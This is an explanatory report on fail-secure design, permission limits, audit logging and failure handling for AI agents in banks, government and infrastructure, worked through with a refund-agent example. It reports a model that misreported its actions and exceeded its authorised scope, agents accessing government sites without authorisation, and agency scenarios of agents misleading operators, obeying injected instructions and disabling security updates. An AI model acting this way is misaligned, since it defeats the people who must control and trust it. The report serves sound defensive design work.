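# Fail-secure behaviour and evidence requirements for AI systems in finance, government and critical infrastructure

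## What high-security settings require beyond a capable model

Fail-secure behaviour means that a system keeps its protections in force when part of it fails, so that the failure gives nobody access or powers they should not have. Engineers have long required this of locks, firewalls and operating systems. The requirement now extends to AI agents, because banks, government bodies and infrastructure operators have begun to let language models move money, change records and maintain live systems. These organisations must answer for the results, so besides proving that an agent can do its task, they need to show on whose behalf it acts, what it may do, what record it leaves, whether anyone can reproduce its results, and what happens when a component or control stops working.

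### Agents, tool calls and the limits of a test score

A language model on its own produces text. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government security agencies describe an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Such a system also includes tools, outside data sources, memory and planning steps.

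A model acts through tool calls. Developers give it a list of functions it may request, such as looking up an account or sending an email. When the model's output names a function and its inputs, ordinary software runs that function with whatever credentials the organisation has supplied and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, distinguish agents from chatbots by their tools, which "can change state in the world".

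Suppose a bank runs an agent that pays refunds of up to 500 dollars on its own and sends larger ones to a member of staff. A customer complains of being charged 80 dollars twice. The model requests the account history, finds both charges, and outputs a request to the payment function with an amount and an account number. No money moves until the bank's software runs that request, so the bank can still check it first.

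Financial companies are already using AI agents. Hsu and colleagues cite reports that 20,000 employees of the US bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week. Stripe's staff review those changes before merging them, and DBS's agents produce drafts for employees. The refund agent's output reaches the customer's account without human review.

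Suppose the refund agent decides 990 of 1,000 test complaints correctly. That is good evidence about its judgement on similar complaints, but it doesn't show who gave the agent authority to pay, whether anything would stop a payment of 5,000 dollars, what an investigator would find in the records a year later, or what happens to a payment request when the service that checks the limit is down. A demonstration has the same gaps, since presenters normally choose a day when everything works. Hsu and colleagues would therefore withhold their proposed assurance document from any agent that fails a safety floor, a condition it must meet however well it performs on average.

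Even the 990 may be unreliable. The six agencies warn that current security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real deployment conditions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a more capable model because of its conduct. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than the company's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools and services even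 where that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, described the decision as a delay and added that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

This account is the developer's report of its own tests, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how often such conduct would occur in its refund system. It does bear on where the bank should put its controls. If a capable model can misreport its actions, the agent's own summary cannot serve as the record of them, and if it can exceed its task, its powers must be limited by software it cannot alter. On the day of the news, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went beyond test scores and called for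 structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Its ideal was the safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument about risk, though it acknowledged the difficulty of making one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Fail-secure, fail-closed, fail-open and fail-safe

An electrically locked door to a bank's server room can be fail-safe or fail-secure, depending on what its lock does when the power goes out. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay shut, so it releases in an outage and people inside can escape a fire. More generally, a fail-safe system responds to failure by moving to a condition that avoids physical or other direct harm. A fail-secure lock stays shut in an outage because it needs power to open, so a thief can't get in by cutting the cable.

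If the lock has a battery and the power cut takes down only the computer that holds the staff list, the badge reader can no longer check who may enter. If it then refuses every badge, it fails closed, meaning that it blocks an action when the control that should approve or reject it is unavailable. If it admits everyone, it fails open, meaning that it allows the action without that check.

Failing closed is the usual way to make software fail-secure, but it does not guarantee it. If an outage stops the refund agent's payments but an intruder can still use the agent's credentials to open every customer's file, the system is not fail-secure, even though its payment function has failed closed.

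The server-room door also shows how fail-safe and fail-secure can conflict, because the bolt that keeps a thief out may trap a technician inside. A shop's emergency exit, the example in Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, avoids this conflict by letting people out in an emergency without letting anyone in from outside. The design treats entry and exit as separate actions, each with its own failure behaviour. The bank can design its agent the same way, so that when the limit-checking service goes down, the agent can no longer make payments but can still pass complaints to a staff queue. This would be the agent's safe state, the defined and tested condition that a system enters when it cannot continue normally.

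The reasoning behind fail-closed software goes back to the early days of shared computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including "fail-safe defaults", which it credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The principle concerns access, not physical harm as the name may suggest to a modern reader. It says to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which means that the system denies access unless a rule allows it.

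They argue that mistakes are easier to notice when access depends on explicit permission. The designers of a large system will overlook something. If the system requires explicit permission, an oversight tends to cause a wrongful refusal, and somebody soon complains. With a list of exclusions, an oversight tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody may ever find out. For example, if the refund agent can send refunds only to the card that made the purchase, it will sometimes block a customer whose card has expired, and that customer will call the bank. If the rule only forbids refunds to known fraudulent accounts, the agent will pay every fraudster the bank has not yet identified.

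Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with "complete mediation", which requires the system to check authority for every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Half a century later, the six agencies based one of their scenarios on that weakness. In it, a customer-support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, and an attacker compromises a scheduling component with broad access, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

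The 1975 argument has limits, some of them visible in the paper, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They count unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, so an attacker who halts all refunds by crashing the checking service has done real damage to a system that fails closed. They also expect people to detect a wrongful refusal quickly, which assumes that somebody is waiting for the answer. An unattended agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, without alerting anyone.

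The US government later turned the idea into specific controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control SC-7(18), "Fail Secure", requires organisations to "prevent systems from entering unsecure states" when a device that guards the system's boundary, such as a firewall, fails. Control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", leaves the organisation to specify the known state, the types of failure covered and the components they affect, and the information about the system's state that must be preserved. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, includes SC-7(18) in its moderate and high baselines and SC-24 in its high baseline.

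According to NIST's supplemental guidance, as it appears in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, failing in a known state protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, failing in a known safe state helps to prevent injury and destruction of property, and saved state information makes it easier to restart. SC-24 thus covers both fail-secure and fail-safe behaviour, and it leaves the organisation to settle any conflict between them. Terminology also varies, and STIG Viewer's *Secure Controls Framework* applies the label "Fail Secure" to a requirement to fail to a known state. But a known state may not be secure. A bank could enter "all refunds proceed" in the first blank of SC-24, and its system would then fail to a known state that protects nothing.

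### What is at stake in each setting

In finance, an agent can make payments in error, and once the money has reached an account elsewhere, recovering it depends on the recipient, the recipient's bank or a court. The agencies describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late, which gives the money time to move further. An agent can also repeat a fault very quickly. It could issue 2,000 wrongful refunds of $500, a total of $1 million, without any of them reaching a member of staff. Hsu and colleagues point out that when many agents share a platform, one compromised entry in the tool catalogue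 or one overly broad credential template appears in all of them at once.

Government bodies hold information that people often had no choice about giving, and make decisions that people cannot obtain elsewhere. Disclosing that information is the clearest example of irreversible harm. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that an army may be able to replace a tactical plan it knows has leaked. There is no such remedy for a leaked medical history or informant's name. Wrong decisions also spread when one office relies on another's records. In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents together approve payments or update records, and an error results. Fragmented logs and opaque reasoning then make it hard to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance. If such an error stopped a citizen's benefit, the authority would be unable to tell them why.

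Failures in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport, can also cause physical harm that no later correction undoes. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. In another, a small flaw makes several agents hand ambiguous subtasks back and forth until resources run short. Some then produce false outputs, which agents further down the chain accept as true. The agencies constructed these examples to illustrate how harm could spread, so they don't show how often it does. Refusing a command is also least likely to be harmless in infrastructure. A system should block a stranger's command to a pump, but blocking the operator's emergency command because the identity service is down may flood a town.

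### The joint guidance of May 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced its guidance on securing agentic AI on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this was the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on agentic AI. It has over 100 recommendations and no force of law, though the firm expects that it may influence regulators.

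The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as permissions that the system checks once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include agents that reach a goal by an unintended shortcut, mislead their operators, or follow malicious instructions hidden in their input.
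- Structural risks stem from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, along which one failure can set off others.
- Accountability risks follow from opaque decisions and scattered logs, which obscure the cause of an action.

In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and consider other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes altogether. In the conclusion, they make a milder recommendation of "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks. They also say that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

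The two passages do not quite agree, and the body of the document includes controls for high-impact actions, such as prior human approval and credentials that the system issues only when they are needed. Mayer Brown reads the whole document as advice to start small and proceed step by step, a reading that fits the conclusion better than it fits the word "only".

A single refund of 80 dollars is low-risk, and the bank can often correct it. But the refund agent also reads customers' sensitive account histories, and its errors can accumulate. On the strict reading, the bank should not deploy it. On the gradual reading, the bank might start with an agent that only drafts refunds for staff to approve, then let it pay refunds itself once there is evidence that the limits hold.

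### Five requirements

The evidence that the bank would need falls under five heads, and the agencies have recommendations on each.

- Identity: the bank must be able to trace every action to one particular agent and to the person or organisation whose authority it carries, which is why the agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys.
- Policy: software outside the model must check each proposed action against written rules before it runs, at what the agencies call a policy decision point.
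- Audit: the system must store who did what, under which rule, on what basis and with what result, in logs that the agent cannot write to.
- Reproducibility: an investigator must be able to reconstruct or repeat a decision, although, as the agencies note, prompts that look identical can lead an agent to different actions.
- Fail-secure design: when a component or a control stops working, the system must enter a tested safe state with its protections still in force; the agencies' own default for uncertain situations is that the agent stops and refers the matter to a human reviewer.

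A weakness in one area can undo the work in another. In the procurement scenario, the logs were complete but misleading because the attacker was using the agent's identity. An organisation therefore has to test all five areas together, on the system it actually runs. It also has to gather the results into an evidence package, the organised set of claims, tests, settings and records that supports its statements about that system. This package is separate from certification, which is an independent body's formal statement that something meets a published standard.

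## Defining the deployment and the claim to be supported

Before the bank can show that its refund agent is fit to pay out money, it has to say exactly which agent it means. Hsu and colleagues assess a deployment, meaning one specific combination of model, software, tools, credentials, settings and owner, in use for a stated purpose. The name of the model or product is not enough to identify a deployment, because the same model can draft letters in one department and pay customers in another, and the bank decides which accounts the product can reach and how much it can spend. For example, a copy of the refund agent can cost someone money if it has live payment credentials, but not if it only has read-only access to a test database.

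*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers for money laundering in shadow mode, alongside the bank's real process. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against the United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. The fault was in a setting, so testing the model alone would not have found it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 review of language models in network operations, draws a similar conclusion from a synthesis of other work, without measuring it directly. It finds that reliability depends critically on the control system around the model, especially once the agent can change things.

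### What identifies a deployment

For Hsu and colleagues, a deployment's identity has at least seven parts. For the refund agent, the bank would record:

- the model and its exact version;
- the surrounding software, often called the harness, with its rules and settings;
- the tools: account lookup, refund payment, customer notice and staff queue;
- the credentials and roles, such as read access to card transactions and the right to pay from one refunds account;
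- the environment, including the company that hosts the model;
- the accountable owner, a named manager in card services;
- the time at which this configuration was in force.

The time matters because the other parts change. When a supplier updates the model or a colleague adds a tool to a shared catalogue, the bank has a different deployment, even though nobody there decided to change it. A better model does not remove the need to define the deployment and the claim. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which covered consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

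### A claim that can fail

Suppose the bank claims that the agent is safe, and the agent then pays 2,000 dollars to a stranger. The bank can reply that no system is perfect and the case was unusual, because its claim did not state a limit that the payment broke.

In 2025 MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, asked its community what evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. MLCommons gave a partial answer in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), written for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The response argued that assurance should cover a defined context, defined permitted and prohibited actions, and the institution's controls, rather than an unbounded claim that a system is "safe".

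The most developed version of this idea is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated as a working draft in September 2026 under MLCommons' sponsorship. The institution claims that its agent functions reliably within an operating boundary, and it describes that boundary on four axes. In their notation, the scope of a deployment D is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

- T is the autonomy tier: how much the agent does alone, and who or what takes over when it cannot continue.
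- O is the operational design domain: the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure for which the institution intends the agent.
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the sets of permitted and prohibited action classes, which together make up one axis.
- C is the control envelope: the layers of containment around the agent.

The finished Profile is P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}. It adds to S(D) the evidence (E), the floors (F), the conditions under which the claim remains valid (V), and the identity of the issuer, subject and method, with signatures (I).

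The claim is falsifiable because each value in S(D) implies a test that the deployment could fail. The autonomy claim fails if approval logs show staff approving everything by reflex. The domain claim fails if the agent continues after a case has left the agent's domain. The action claim fails if the agent's credentials permit something outside A⁺, even if the agent has never tried it. The control claim fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

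The draft is less clear about the effect of a breach. It treats an agent's proceeding outside its domain as disproving the claim, but it also provides that the claim no longer holds once the agent operates outside any part of S(D). A bank could exploit this by arguing that a 5,000-dollar payment was out of scope, so the claim did not cover it. On that reading, no breach could count against the bank. Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its bounds, so the better reading is that a breach by the agent shows the claim to be false. If the bank itself raises the limit, the claim ends, but it may have been true until then.

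### Autonomy tiers

The tiers adapt the scales that engineers use for automated driving and aviation.

| Tier | What the agent does | What takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | Not applicable, as the person is the operator |
| T1 | Helps with single actions; a person starts each one | The person, continuously |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps; a person approves every material action | The person, continuously |
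| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits; asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Works within its limits without approval at the time; software blocks everything else | The system, by entering a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards |
| U | Unprofiled: the limits or the fallback are unspecified | Undefined |

A deployment's tier must be supported by evidence of how it operates. If staff must approve every action but do so without looking, the agent is at T3 regardless of its settings. A higher tier does not always mean more risk. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-built T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is slow or inattentive.

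The refund agent has features of both T3 and T4. It passes large refunds to a person, as a T3 agent would, but no person is on hand to review an 80-dollar refund, and when the limit-checking service fails, the software must stop payments by itself. T3 is the closer fit because the draft's T3 example is a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts alone and escalates the rest. The bank should still add the safe-state tests that T4 requires.

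The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB, in final guidance of October 2026, called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. The 500-dollar threshold is one such trigger, but it is crude on its own. A 40-dollar complaint from an apparent scam victim also deserves a person's attention, so the bank should add triggers for suspected fraud and for conflicting records.

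### The domain and the permitted actions

Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance, from dispute resolution to margin calls, and treat the list as open-ended. The refund agent's domain might be complaints from retail customers in one country about duplicate or incorrect card charges for purchases made in the last 90 days. The agent also has to detect when a case falls outside that domain. If a customer's complaint about a duplicate charge turns into a request for a mortgage holiday, the agent should stop and pass the case on.

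*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same concept beyond finance and defines the domain by what an agent is allowed to do as well as what it is able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it. Once an agent leaves its domain, all guarantees that depend on the domain lapse, and a planned response brings the agent to a safe state.

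For actions, the draft has twelve classes, roughly in order of how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Example | Can the institution undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile figures in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Prepare an email | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
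| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Execute a payment | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it amplifies risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | It amplifies risk |

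A refund is a payment, so it belongs in A9. A wire transfer of 5 million dollars belongs there too, because the classes do not depend on size. The bank must therefore permit only part of A9 and put the 500-dollar limit in the control envelope. The draft's example of a coding agent similarly permits only one kind of internal writing.

An action claim fails if the credentials permit anything outside A⁺, so anything the bank leaves off the permitted list is forbidden. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of basing access on permission. The prohibited list is still useful because testers can see from it what to attempt, and outsiders can see what the bank has ruled out. A human clerk would know without being told that refund work does not include changing a customer's credit limit, but the FSB no longer encourages firms to rely on comparing AI to employees. The Express Tribune reports that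 the final guidance dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

### The control envelope

Hsu and colleagues catalogue 55 controls in six layers, of which four apply to any agent:

- The model layer includes instructions to plan before acting, cite evidence and refuse work outside the task.
- The tool layer includes narrow credentials and caps on the value, number and speed of transactions.
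- The harness layer includes approval steps, logs of every tool call and a way to interrupt the agent.
- The environment layer includes separation from other systems, limits on network access and the ability to roll back changes.

Teams of agents need a further layer that covers trust between the agents, and shared platforms need one that covers the central software for registering and updating agents.

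The bank should not base its claim on the model layer. Tuan and Sanyal point out that instructions in a prompt work only with some probability, and that a model can fail to follow them under attack or in unusual cases. A payment function that rejects any amount above 500 dollars enforces that limit whatever the model does. A cap on each payment is not enough, however, because it does not limit how many payments the agent makes. A further cap of 20,000 dollars a day would stop the agent after 40 payments of 500 dollars.

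A Profile describes the controls that an institution has chosen and shows whether they are real. The institution and its regulators decide whether those controls are sufficient, so a bank could hold an accurate Profile for a badly contained agent.

### The refund agent's claim

| Element | What the bank claims | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| T | T3: pays up to 500 dollars alone; refers larger, unclear or suspicious cases to staff | A 700-dollar refund without a staff decision |
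| O | Retail card complaints in one country, about charges in the last 90 days | The agent settles a complaint about a loan |
| A⁺ | Read, analyse, route, write case notes, send a standard notice, refund the card that made the purchase | The credentials allow any other action |
| A⁻ | All other payments; closing cases; blocking cards; regulatory filings; changing permissions or limits; creating or instructing other agents | One prohibited action gets through in a test |
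| C | Payment cap, daily cap, logs that the agent cannot alter, staff queue, payments stop if the limit check is down | A control exists in the documents but not in the live system |

The agent must never pay a new recipient, raise its own limit or split a $1,200 refund into three payments of $400. The ban on splitting needs a separate check on the total paid for each complaint, because each $400 payment would pass a check on individual amounts.

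Several changes would void the claim: extending the service to business customers, adding a tool that closes accounts, removing the daily cap, appointing a new owner, letting another agent send it work, or installing a model version that could behave differently. A new logo on the staff screen would not affect it. Cases in between, such as rewording one line of the prompt, are harder to judge. The bank should at least repeat some of the tests after such a rewording, because evaluations can be sensitive to wording. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full new evaluation. In both of their worked examples, the claim lapses after one month even if nothing changes.

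### Neighbouring questions

Banks already collect other kinds of assurance that are easily mistaken for evidence about the deployment. One is model and product evaluation, which measures how well a system does defined tasks. The *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder*, a prototype from MLCommons (2025), rates products on specific tasks, and two of its questions are whether the agent can do the task and whether it will stay confined to it. A good rating can reduce the testing the bank has to do, but it cannot show what happens once the bank's staff have given the product wider credentials.

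Institutional governance concerns whether the organisation manages AI risk through sound processes. For instance, the bank's risk committee decides that unattended refunds are acceptable up to 500 dollars. Identity concerns which agent is calling and on whose authority, and runtime control determines whether this particular payment should proceed now. JPMorganChase's response to the FSB listed practices that relate to all three, including delegated authority, runtime enforcement, escalation boundaries and clear human accountability. The Profile would add one statement per deployment of what the agent may do and how good the evidence for it is.

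Hsu and colleagues show how the parts would work together for an agent that handles payment exceptions. The agent's credential refers to its Profile, so the payments platform can check what the agent may do. If the agent tries to move funds, the runtime control blocks and logs the attempt. When the supplier ships a new model version, the Profile is suspended until the bank has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

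### Shared platforms and teams of agents

The refund agent has a fixed list of tools, but many agents in finance do not. Stripe's internal platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continuously create and modify their own agents. A single Profile covering all of these agents and tools would be too broad to rule anything out.

Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Platform Baseline Profile, which claims that certain limits hold in every session on the platform: no agent exceeds a stated autonomy tier without passing a stated check, software makes certain actions unavailable, and no session reaches data outside its authorised context. Because the claim covers every session, one counterexample refutes it. Each agent built on the platform has its own Profile and inherits the platform's controls, so a bank with thousands of agents has much less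 assurance work to do. But if the platform's claim fails, every Profile that depends on it fails too. The bank must then stop all those agents at once or run them without a valid claim, and it would be under considerable pressure to keep them running. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this concentration of risk and regard testing such platforms under attack as an unsolved problem.

A team of agents can produce results that no single agent could. Suppose a second agent at the bank handles card replacements. It cannot make payments, but it can link a new card to an old one so that payments to the old card reach the new one. The refund agent can make payments, but only to the card used for the purchase. If a thief persuades the card agent to link a stolen account to a new card and then complains of a duplicate charge, the thief receives the refund, even though each agent has stayed within its own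 permissions. The draft therefore requires the identity of such a system to include how the agents communicate, who may delegate what, and how credentials pass between them. The institution must also record the combined action in a joint Profile and test the system as a whole.

### Where the scheme is untested or does not fit

The Profile is a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues report no trial of it. They do not yet know whether two reviewers would assign the same agent to the same tier, and they concede that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. MLCommons' letter to the FSB supports the same approach, but it is not independent, because it comes from a working group that Hsu co-chairs.

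Tuan and Sanyal's Agent Operational Envelope also has five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules, and a level of autonomy from L0 (suggest) to L3 (delegate). A run complies only if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the subject areas, and satisfies all the safety properties and rules. This is a more precise test of a log than anything in S(D), although the envelope has no counterpart to C. Both schemes still leave a lot of discretion. Tuan and Sanyal's example compliance agent may file suspicious-activity reports at level L2, whereas Hsu and colleagues forbid their financial-crime agent to make any regulatory filing.

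Tests can still miss parts of the boundary after it is written down. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from a formal map of each industry's concepts and rules, and compared them with scenarios built around invented user types. Their method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for the invented users. Its lead over plain prompting was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

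Hsu and colleagues suggest that other sectors could adopt the framework if experts rewrote the details, especially those of the domain. The action classes would also need work, because none of the twelve covers a physical act such as opening a valve, which an infrastructure operator would need to put near the top of the scale. Reading data ranks lowest, and a footnote excludes leaks and theft, so the scale omits the irreversible harm that matters most to many government bodies. The Profile also excludes fairness and the adequacy of cybersecurity, so the bank would need separate evidence that an intruder cannot take over the agent.

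Open-ended agents are the hardest to describe. MLCommons observes that any moderately advanced agent with a natural-language interface could in theory fail far outside its purpose. A personal-finance assistant, for example, might design a virus on request. The bank can close the list of tools and restrict customer notices to standard texts, but it cannot list everything that a free conversation might contain. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer presents the same problem with actions, because that one tool may reach most of the twelve classes. Performance evidence also favours narrow designs. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found moderate reliability gains over 24 months in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks.

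Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of any deployment whose owner cannot list its tools on request, and invite comment on whether the framework should accommodate such systems at all. Until someone shows how it could, U is the accurate entry for an agent whose owner cannot say what it can reach.

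## Deciding what the system does when a part fails

In its claim for the refund agent, the bank promises that payments stop if the limit check is down. That covers only one action and one failed part. The agent also relies on a hosted model, a database of card transactions, a log store and a staff queue, and any of them can fail while the rest keep running. If the bank has not decided in advance what the agent should do when each one fails, the outcome depends on how a programmer handled unexpected errors, which often means trying again or skipping the check.

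### Listing the failures and choosing a response

The bank starts by listing every component that the agent needs in order to act, including the controls around it. Each component can return errors, stop responding, slow down, or return stale data, which used to be correct. Errors are the easiest to handle because the component reports them to the software that called it. Slow responses require a deadline. If the limit-checking service has not responded within two seconds, for example, the payment function treats it as down. Data needs a time stamp and a maximum age because stale data otherwise looks the same as current data.

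In October 2011 the US broker Knight Capital ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still generating price quotes from that data. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a disciplinary order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

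For each failure, the bank then chooses a response for each class of action. The agent can refuse the action, continue within tighter limits, hand the case to a person, or give way to a conventional system, meaning the ordinary software or manual procedure that can do the job without AI. The refund agent's table might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Paying refunds | Reading transactions | Handling the complaint |
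|---|---|---|---|
| Limit check stops, or takes over two seconds | Refuse | Continue, for the complaining customer only | Hand over to staff |
| Transaction data is over an hour old | Refuse | Continue, with the data's age in the case note | Hand over to staff |
| Log store stops | Refuse | Refuse | Hand over to staff |
| Hosted model stops | No requests arise | No requests arise | Switch to the old web form |
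| Staff queue stops | Refuse | Refuse | Switch to the telephone line |

The rule for the log store is strict because the bank could not explain a payment it had no record of. The staff queue is easy to leave off the list because it is the fallback for most of the other failures. When the queue is down, the agent has nowhere to send an unclear case, and the bank's claim that a person takes over is no longer true.

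Staff can also take over only a limited amount of work. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully review. If an agent settles 2,000 complaints a day and staff can handle 300, a day-long outage would leave 1,700 customers waiting, so the bank has to consider the consequences of the delay.

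### A rule for refusing or continuing

While a check is down, the bank cannot tell which calls the policy would have denied. At its simplest, the choice is to allow them all or refuse them all. Let q be the share of calls that the policy would deny, h the harm from each of those calls if it goes through, and d the cost of delaying a legitimate call. Allowing everything costs q·h per call on average. Refusing everything costs (1−q)·d, because only the legitimate calls suffer from the delay. Refusing is therefore better when

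q·h > (1−q)·d

The figures below are invented. The second system recommends how to reroute electricity after a line fault in a power grid. A policy check screens each recommendation before it reaches the control room, and the remaining lines may overload if a recommendation is delayed.

| | Refund agent | Grid adviser |
|---|---|---|
| q, share the policy would deny | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| h, harm of each in dollars | 500 | 10,000 |
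| d, cost of each delay in dollars | 1 | 50 |
| Average cost of allowing a call | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Average cost of refusing a call | 0.99 | 49.95 |
| Cheaper choice | Refuse | Continue |

The two costs are equal when q = d/(h+d), which is about 0.2% for the refund agent and 0.5% for the grid adviser. The refund agent's q is far enough above its break-even point that the bank would still be right to refuse if its estimate of q were five times too high. The grid adviser's q is below its break-even point by a similar factor.

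The same arithmetic can support continuing within limits. If the bank allowed refunds of only up to 50 dollars during an outage, h would fall to 50 and the cost of allowing a call would fall to 50 cents, which is less than the 99 cents that refusing costs. But this works only if something other than the failed service enforces the 50-dollar limit. The same is true of the original 500-dollar limit. If only the failed service enforces it, h could be as high as the balance of the refunds account.

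### What the averages leave out

The bank would estimate q from ordinary days, but an outage may not happen on an ordinary day. A thief who has stolen the agent's credentials and finds that the policy check blocks every payment has a good reason to crash the check. If 300 of the next 1,000 calls come from the thief, q is at least 0.3, and allowing a call costs about 150 dollars on average instead of 5. The grid adviser has a much smaller margin for error in q, because five forbidden recommendations in a thousand, instead of one, are enough to reverse the decision.

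If a system continues whenever its check fails, attackers have a reason to break the check. Failing closed, which means stopping when the check fails, removes that reason, but an attacker who only wants to stop refunds would still have one. The bank therefore has to protect the checking service against overload whether the system fails open or closed.

The harm h is also an average, and very different risks can have the same average. A figure of 10,000 dollars could mean that every forbidden call does 10,000 dollars of damage, or that 999 in a thousand do none and one does 10 million. An operator who sees a few outages a year will not see enough of them for the average to be a reliable guide, and no amount of saved time compensates for a death. For acts that nobody can undo, such as wiring money abroad or disclosing an informant's name, the organisation should set a fixed rule to refuse,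 regardless of the calculation. Stopping can also do irreversible harm, since an average delay cost of 50 dollars may include an evening when a hospital loses power.

Delay also does more harm the longer it lasts. A refund that arrives an hour late does the customer almost no harm, but after ten days somebody may have missed a rent payment. The bank could therefore refuse at first and bring in extra staff after a set number of hours.

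Finally, the rule applies to each call separately, but Kaptein and colleagues argue that many violations lie in a sequence of steps, such as reading a database and then sending an external email. The bank can let its agent keep reading transactions during an outage only because the agent can't send them anywhere except the staff queue. Kaptein and colleagues also define the organisation's aim differently, as getting as much work done as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds. This limit prevents a large gain in speed from justifying a large risk, which the simple rule allows.

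### Knight Capital and the case for failing closed

Some people regard failing closed as the only acceptable default for controls that a regulator requires, such as credit limits or sanctions checks. They argue that the firm should not weigh the harm of stopping against the risk of continuing without the check, because the law requires the check, other people bear part of the loss if it is missing, and staff deciding during an outage will be under pressure to keep the business running.

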